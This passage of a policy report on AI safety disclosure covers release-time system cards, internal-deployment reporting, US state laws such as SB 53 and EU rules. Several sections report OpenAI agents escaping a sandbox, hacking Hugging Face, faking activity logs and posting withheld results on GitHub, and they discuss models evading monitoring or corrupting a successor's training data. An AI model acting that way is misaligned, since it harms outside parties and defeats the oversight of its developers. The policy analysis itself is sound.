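- An API-only coding model, with no document.
- Two research models, with no documents.

The company's record doesn't change, but its rate does:

| Counting rule | Releases counted | With a document | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases; results must be for the named model; addendum doesn't count | 8 | 3 (38%) | 2 (25%) |
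| Same, but addendum counts | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Same, without research models | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| Same, and the flagship's card covers every version it mentions | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| Same, without the preview and the API-only model | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |

The company could truthfully advertise a perfect record using the last rule, while a critic using the first could truthfully say that it published on time for only a quarter of its releases.

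The fairest count starts with every model that outside customers can use in their work, including previews, restricted releases and API-only models. Customers depend on these models as much as on a model in a chat product. Leaving out API-only releases would also hide the cases where customers have to supply the most protections themselves. Research models should have a separate rate. They can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them, but most customers never use them. Counting them with the rest would also make a company that shares many small experiments look more secretive than one that keeps them private.

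**Does a family card cover the smaller versions?** SemiAnalysis assumed it doesn't, which is strict but easy to apply. A smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the flagship even if it is less capable, so the flagship's scores can mislead the smaller version's users. For catastrophic risks, a company can reasonably argue that tests of its strongest model also cover its weaker ones. A good compromise would be to give credit if the card reports results for the smaller version or explains which of the flagship's results apply to it and why. In the example, the medium version would get credit and the small one would not.

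An addendum should count as publishing if it gives new results for the new model, because a customer looking for a score doesn't much care whether it is in a separate file. An addendum that only announces the model and says the old results still apply should count only if it explains why they do.

The launch date can also be unclear. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026). A safety document published on 4 November would have been on time for people who downloaded the model but late for API customers. The launch date should be the day the first outside customer can use the model. The release of the weights then needs a separate check, because a downloadable model calls for different tests.

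Moonshot also sells a "Highspeed" version of the same model that runs two to three times faster. Counting it as a separate release would lower the company's publication rate, even though customers may be getting the same weights. It makes more sense to count both versions as one model unless the company has changed the weights or the protections.

Researchers should report the share of models that ever got a document, the share that had one at launch, and the typical delay. A company that is always two days late and one that is always six months late would both have an on-time rate of zero. To calculate the delay, researchers need the date of the first version, which is harder to find when a company shows only the date of its latest update. They can use archived copies of the web page, but those show only that the document existed by a certain day.

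## Is the moment of release the right time to require disclosure?

A good reason to require companies to publish at release is that a launch has a date, so researchers can tell how late a safety document is. But by then a company's staff may have been using the model for months, and the model may already have caused harm.

### The case for release

Before launch, only the company's staff and testers can use a model. After launch, the public can misuse it or be harmed by its mistakes. An API launch can spread a model especially far, because one customer may build it into a product whose users don't know which model they are talking to.

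Customers need a model's safety information before they start building on it. A business that adopts a model writes instructions for it, tests its own product and makes promises to clients. If the safety document comes out six weeks later and shows that attackers can easily hijack the model, the business has to redo some of that work or accept the weakness. Publishing on time should take the developer much less work, since it needed most of the test results to decide whether to launch.

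A missing document is also easy to notice if it is due at release. Reporters could see from Google's website that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, but nobody outside a company can see when its staff start using a new model. Even the company may struggle to name a date. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal systems can change continuously through more training and redeployment, so there is probably no natural moment to report on them.

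California's lawmakers drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the working group behind the report wanted public transparency rules to come first and to cover pre-deployment assessments, among other subjects. A company has finished those assessments by launch day, so it has little excuse for publishing them later.

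The argument for a strict deadline is somewhat weaker for API-only models than for models with downloadable weights. If a safety document reveals a serious problem a month after an API launch, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model. It can't do either for copies people have already downloaded.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

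A duty to publish at release would not have required a document on the unreleased model. A card for Sol would also have been a poor guide, because OpenAI had turned off Sol's safeguards for the test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, as saying that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

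OpenAI had disclosed another case a day earlier. An unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. Two months before the disclosure, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning any misbehavior. A company can therefore advertise a model's strengths long before a release-based rule requires it to discuss the risks.

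Internal models can also affect the products customers eventually get, because companies use them to write code, generate training data and test other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research or corrupt its successor's training data. The successor's system card might then include test results that the earlier model had helped to distort.

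### Why California's law did not cover the attack

SB 53 separately requires companies to report incidents to the state, even if they involve an unreleased model. That rule didn't apply either, according to Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, who told lawmakers in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

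AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
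- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the item on deception could apply. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is worded more narrowly. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives no test for that.

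The attack is therefore a better argument for lowering the threshold for reporting incidents than for abandoning disclosure at release. OpenAI itself asked for a related change in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Companies would then be less likely to miss such incidents, but the public would learn about them only if the law also required public disclosure. Incident reports currently go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law.

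### Periodic risk reports

A company can publish on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a launch. Anthropic publishes both at launch and on a schedule, and has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

A scheduled report can cover several models together, including some that outsiders can't use. It also gives a company a reason to reassess an older model when there is no launch to prompt a review. The model's risk may have changed since its release because customers have found new uses for it or attackers have found new ways to exploit it.

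Scheduled reporting also delays disclosure. OpenAI took at least 70 days to disclose the GitHub incident, and a rule requiring a report every 90 days wouldn't necessarily have been faster, so serious incidents need a separate deadline.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

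### Disclosures about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for covering models before release. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Including models that customers can also use closes a loophole.

They group the information into four categories and weigh the benefits and risks of each:

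| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risks | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; test scores; share of internal computing the models use | Shows how fast internal AI is advancing | Reveals business strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Publish after a short delay, or in summary |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work people review | Shows where an accident could do most damage | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | Publish a summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
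| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; misalignment test scores | Lets outsiders judge the protections and find weaknesses | Helps attackers or a misaligned model evade them | Keep sensitive details confidential |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; response to bad behavior | Shows whether the company manages its models responsibly | Harms its reputation; may discourage it from examining itself | Let outsiders review it in confidence |

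The paper treats alignment training differently from safeguards. Describing how a company trains a model to behave will generally not give attackers a specific weakness to exploit, while describing its monitoring might. This weakens the security argument for vague accounts of alignment training in system cards, although a company may still want to keep its methods from competitors.

Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities for companies unwilling to disclose everything: what bad behavior the company watches for and how it would respond, how much its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, which protections apply to the internal models, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last would also interest API customers, because a fault in the training process could affect the model they buy.

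They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They admit that "significant" needs a clearer definition, and they discuss requiring an update whenever a change invalidates the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. A company with nothing important to report could mostly reaffirm the old argument, but it would still have to disclose new uses on sensitive tasks. However, the company would decide when its own argument had failed, and frequent updates could encourage rushed work.

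The proposal is untested as a whole, and its cost is unknown because the paper doesn't estimate the staff time required. The paper argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, since their published safety frameworks create a written record that others can later use against them. This protection is weak for internal models, because a false statement about them may never be discovered unless an employee speaks up or an outsider gets access.

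### Confidential reports and outside audits

A confidential report lets a company give a regulator details that would help attackers or competitors if published. The company may also be more candid, because admitting a weakness in private does it less harm. California already requires confidential summaries about internal use. An earlier draft of its law would have made them public.

Customers never see these reports, which is an obvious drawback. A confidential system also depends on the regulator having enough expert staff to challenge the reports. Transformer reports that a single science adviser reviews the summaries California receives. If that person misses a problem, outside researchers can't catch it as they could in a public system card.

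An audit can test whether a company's claims are true in a way that reading the company's own documents cannot. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

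The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows the risk of letting a company set the terms. OpenAI let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behavior more than a month before that period began. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

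A law could give auditors a broader scope. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company that follows a bad plan could still pass.

### Does compulsory publication reward form over substance?

Critics say a company can satisfy a disclosure law by writing well about poor safety work. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes SB 53 for requiring companies to describe their safety practices but not to prove that they work. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, require particular tests or stop a company from releasing a model that fails testing.

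The article compares SB 53 with other disclosure rules: financial reporting did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure isn't enough, but not that it is useless. To judge nutrition labels, for example, one would have to know what people would have eaten without them.

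Some evidence from inside the industry suggests that formal requirements can interfere with safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite said that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The writer had an interest in defending the new policy, but was objecting to particular requirements rather than to publishing, and also supported Risk Reports and a move toward outside review.

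*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the best reply to the critics. Governments don't yet know which safety rules work. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives governments evidence for better rules, if someone checks it. The report therefore calls for better incident reporting and more capacity to assess companies' claims.

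Public documents have already helped critics find weaknesses in companies' safety work. Reviewers faulted xAI for not connecting its danger thresholds to its release decisions, and Mowshowitz was able to challenge Anthropic's verdict on automated research because the company had published its test. Neither example shows that a company changed its behavior as a result. The state has been slower to check companies' compliance. In August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

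A law can make it harder for companies to publish empty documents by requiring specific facts. A customer learns almost nothing from "We test our safeguards rigorously." If a company had to report how many attacks testers tried, how many succeeded and which safeguards were on, it would find it much harder to mislead customers without making a false statement.

### Does liability make companies write less?

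A company that publishes more gives its opponents more to quote in court, so its lawyers may prefer a short, vague document. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack gives them some reason to worry. The state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites monitoring failures that OpenAI itself had reported, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

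Companies may also be choosing their words with the law in mind. Anthropic's new policy describes some of its plans as "public goals" instead of commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked whether the company did this to avoid violating the California and New York laws. The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic may also have wanted goals it could update often.

If publication is compulsory, companies can't take the option a cautious lawyer would consider safest, which is to publish nothing. The California suit relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, so companies already face legal risk over what they say voluntarily. A disclosure law can add to that risk, but it can also set a minimum for what they disclose.

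Lawmakers can also protect companies that make honest mistakes. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill added that exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

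So far, SB 53 has not stopped companies from publishing long documents. Anthropic published cards of 244 and 319 pages in the first six months after the law took effect. This is only weak evidence that the law doesn't discourage candor, because the cards might have been more candid without it, and nobody outside Anthropic can see what the company's lawyers removed.

A more worrying possibility is that companies will test less, since the easiest way to avoid publishing an embarrassing result is not to run the test. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about internal governance, but it also applies to model tests. A rule that only requires companies to publish the results they have would make the problem worse. Requiring companies to run a minimum set of tests and explain any they skip would remove much of the incentive to test less.

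### What could replace a release disclosure?

A periodic report could replace the general parts of a system card, such as the company's full argument about catastrophic risk. It could replace the whole card only if the company promised not to launch any model before a report covered it and included its test results, which would make the report a form of release disclosure. A more practical arrangement is a full report every few months and a shorter document at each launch on what has changed. Anthropic did something close to this with its August report and the Fable 5.1 card.

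The other alternatives can supplement disclosure at release but not replace it. A customer choosing between two API models on launch day needs to know how often each one fails and which safeguards come with it. A report on internal deployment may describe different models under different protections, and a confidential report never reaches the customer. An audit can show the customer whether the developer's figures are credible, but the developer still has to publish them.

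Charnock and colleagues considered putting internal-use information into system cards, which would save companies from creating a new document. They preferred a separate regular report because a card would tend to leave out internal research and testing that didn't lead to the released model, and because disclosure would end if the company stopped publishing cards.

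## What must be published under US law today?

California is the only state that already requires AI companies to publish a report on each new frontier model. No federal law requires such a report. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 covers API-only releases, but a company can comply by publishing a far shorter document than OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards.

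### Who has to publish

SB 53 places its duties on "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or started a training run meant to pass that figure. A business that builds a product on another company's API does not become one by doing so. New York's law uses the same definition and excludes companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If a clinic offers patients an assistant built on a frontier model, SB 53 doesn't require the clinic to tell them which model it is or where to find the developer's report.

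The law requires more of "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a small laboratory owned by a big retailer would count as a large frontier developer. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would not, even if its model was the most capable in the world. A company that first passes $500 million in 2027 joins the category in 2028.

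### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. AGORA's copy of the law lists seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
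- its intended uses
- any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use

None of the seven items concerns a safety test, so a smaller frontier developer can comply by publishing a document with no safety results.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework for this model.

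A company can comply by including this information in a system card or model card, without publishing a separate document. Even a 300-page card would fall short if it left out the languages the model supports and the company hadn't published them elsewhere. SB 53 encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, but explicitly doesn't require it.

Large developers must also publish the framework and follow it. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its protections, the decision to deploy a model, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

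### A minimal report for an API-only model

Suppose a large developer called Larkfield releases a model called Heron through its API and nowhere else. Larkfield could publish this:

1. Website: the address of Larkfield's home page.
2. Contact: a form on the same site.
3. Release date: 1 December 2026.
4. Languages: English and Spanish.
5. Output: text.
6. Intended uses: writing, coding and data analysis in customers' own software.
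7. Restrictions: customers must follow Larkfield's usage policy, which bans weapons development and cyberattacks.
8. Risk assessments: Larkfield tested whether Heron could give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or escape human control.
9. Results: Heron did not reach any of the thresholds in Larkfield's framework.
10. Outside evaluators: none.
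11. Other steps: Larkfield's safety committee reviewed the results and approved the release, as the framework requires.

This probably satisfies the wording of SB 53, which doesn't set a minimum length for a summary or require scores. "None" is an acceptable answer on outside evaluators because the law requires disclosing only the extent of their involvement. A court might still decide that one sentence is not a summary of a long and complicated assessment. If Larkfield's revenue were below the threshold, it could stop after item 7.

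Customers could learn somewhat more by reading the report together with Larkfield's framework, which has to explain the thresholds. The gap between Heron's report and a typical system card from OpenAI or Anthropic would still be very wide:

| Subject | Heron's report | Typical long system card |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | One sentence on the tests and one on the result | Scores, test conditions and reasons for the verdict |
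| Outside testers | "None" | Names, and sometimes findings |
| Alignment | Nothing beyond the escape test | Short account of the training; many tests for deception and unauthorized actions |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Nothing | Success rates for several kinds of attack |
| Child safety, mental health, bias | Nothing | Separate tests |
| Protections on API requests | Nothing | Some information, spread over several chapters |
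| Languages and contact details | Yes | Sometimes only on another page |

The missing information on protections would matter most to Heron's customers, who couldn't tell from the report whether Larkfield filters API requests, whether it ran its tests with those filters on, or which protections they need to build themselves. SB 53 would require Larkfield to mention a filter only if the framework called for one, for instance because Heron had crossed a threshold. The filter would then be one of the "other steps" Larkfield must summarize.

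### What SB 53 leaves out

The four summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

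Some serious harms don't fit this definition. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack may not count as a catastrophic risk. Thousands of separate frauds could together cost victims well over $1 billion and still fall outside the definition, because no single incident comes close to that amount. The definition also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

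Everyday harms are even further from the threshold, so a developer doesn't have to report how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, mishandles a conversation about suicide or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Other laws may apply once someone gets hurt. In October, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. Such lawsuits can compensate victims or change a product, but they don't give customers test results when a model launches.

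Most alignment training is missing for a different reason. SB 53 requires a summary of the steps a company took under its own framework, so alignment training has to appear only if the framework relies on it. A company that relies on filters and account checks could leave it out completely. A company that counts on its model's good behavior to prevent a catastrophe would have to mention how it secured that behavior, but a sentence or two would probably be enough to comply.

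California's legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in their findings for SB 53. The law makes reporting mandatory but doesn't prescribe a test, scale or format, so readers will find it hard to compare two companies' reports. The legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

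### Redactions and misleading statements

A company may redact trade secrets and security details. It may also redact information to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Those rules are stricter than what most companies promised voluntarily, but they apply only to material a company cuts from a required document. Because that document is a summary, Larkfield could leave every test score out of Heron's report from the start and have nothing to mark as redacted.

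SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It applies outside transparency reports too, so a statement in a blog post or an executive's interview could violate it. It wouldn't cover a false claim about a model's safety for children unless the claim also concerned catastrophic risk.

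SB 53's exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith protects a company that publishes a wrong score by accident. The law doesn't expressly require the company to correct the score. But a company that found the error and left the score on its website would have trouble arguing that it was still acting in good faith.

### What only the state receives

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the office in writing.

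Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the names removed. Readers could use the report to learn how common serious incidents are, but not to decide which company's API to avoid.

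Any disclosure beyond what the law requires is voluntary. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its agents and said it would lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters notes that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Employees are the other possible source. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to journalists. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on the company's response.

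### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

For a company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and the law doesn't specify whether a report published thirty days late counts as one violation or thirty.

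SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that never published its seven items would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53. The Attorney General might be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law instead, since it covers unlawful business practices and SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in violation of its own framework, not by failing to publish a report. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework then called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

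OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had high hacking ability and could also work on its own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its framework, but the company still writes the framework. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it meant by a sentence in its own framework. Clearer wording would have helped outsiders check the release and made a violation easier to prove. The Midas Project can't itself sue for SB 53's penalty.

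### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters reported that it was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) and a public nuisance law (Civil Code section 3494), but not SB 53. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

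The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and did not follow its internal policies. The state also brings a nuisance claim over the testing itself, which it argues puts anyone with an internet connection at risk.

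These laws give the state remedies that aren't in SB 53's penalty section. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proven at trial, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the court orders may matter much more than the fines.

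According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all of them and answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including technical and independent reports. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. As of IBTimes UK's report, no court had ruled on either claim.

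The case could still affect what companies publish. If the state wins on the first claim, companies will have to be able to prove what they say about monitoring and testing, including in documents that SB 53 doesn't require.

### Carrying out SB 53

Much of SB 53's effect depends on decisions California has yet to make. In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues identify three early ones: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

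The law gives California officials limited power to address the first two. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, which leaves room for a very general answer. The law expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to accept federal incident rules in place of the state's own, so the office has no clear power to demand a longer transparency report or a more specific framework.

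The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a "critical first step". It recommends better evaluation and incident reporting, and urges the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Heron's report shows why outside evaluation matters so much to this plan, since officials can't verify a claim such as "did not reach any of the thresholds" just by reading it.

Some of the people best placed to do this work move between the companies and the government. The Carnegie report discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. California benefits from having an official who helped write the most detailed guide to its law, but companies can hire from the same small group and usually pay more.

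### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. The transparency report in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has the same seven items as California's, the same four summaries for large developers, and the same rule on system cards, so Heron's report would meet both states' requirements.

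New York does require more in other areas. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. The company must send internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. It must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement covers the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts. It goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can require other information. The statement isn't a public document about safety, and API customers will learn nothing about a model's behavior from the items listed in the law.

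Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It follows the other two laws on most points but also requires yearly audits by independent third parties, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

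In Illinois, the audits and the duty to have a framework start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the public reports, and a guide by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives the penalties and reporting deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
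|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Trigger for a report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same |
| Public content | Seven basic items; four summaries and a framework from large developers | Same items and summaries; framework "in detail" | Transparency report with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; framework from large developers |
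| Timing | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before deployment |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Incident reports to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

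The three laws are similar enough that a company can probably write one report for all of them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework.

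That fairly describes what the biggest developers face, because few of them could realistically keep a model out of all three states. It is less true for API customers outside those states. They can read the reports, which companies must post on their websites, but only the three states' attorneys general can seek penalties for a late or misleading report.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. A developer with no staff, customers or computers there could fall outside it. A developer that releases its model only through an API can refuse accounts from New York, but a customer elsewhere might still sell New Yorkers a product that runs on the model. The law doesn't define "operating", so it is unclear whether the developer would then have to publish.

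### A separate duty to describe training data

Since 1 January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It applies to many models below SB 53's computing threshold. The data can help explain some of a model's weaknesses, though the law doesn't cover safety tests.

xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their right to free speech. In a commentary on the case, Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and have already posted their summaries. A federal district court turned down xAI's request and the company appealed, according to the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that has joined a brief supporting the law.

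Sokhansanj points out that companies could use the same constitutional arguments against other AI transparency laws. SB 53 would be easier to defend on trade secrets, since it lets companies redact them. The free speech argument is a greater threat, because SB 53 also compels speech by requiring companies to write transparency reports. A company could object most strongly to the risk summaries, because they require it to judge its own product as well as state plain facts such as a release date.

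### No federal duty to publish

No federal law requires an AI company to publish a safety document when it releases a model, whether through an API or otherwise. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) that the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. Congress is still debating bills.

The closest federal measure is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks companies to give federal officials access to new models for 30 days before release, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026). Companies can refuse, and the order as the center describes it doesn't require anyone to publish what the officials find.

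## What must be published under EU law today?

The European Union requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, but not a document about the model's safety. Most of what a company has to write about risk goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice adds a public safety summary, but companies can omit it under certain conditions.

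### What goes to the regulator, to customers and to the public

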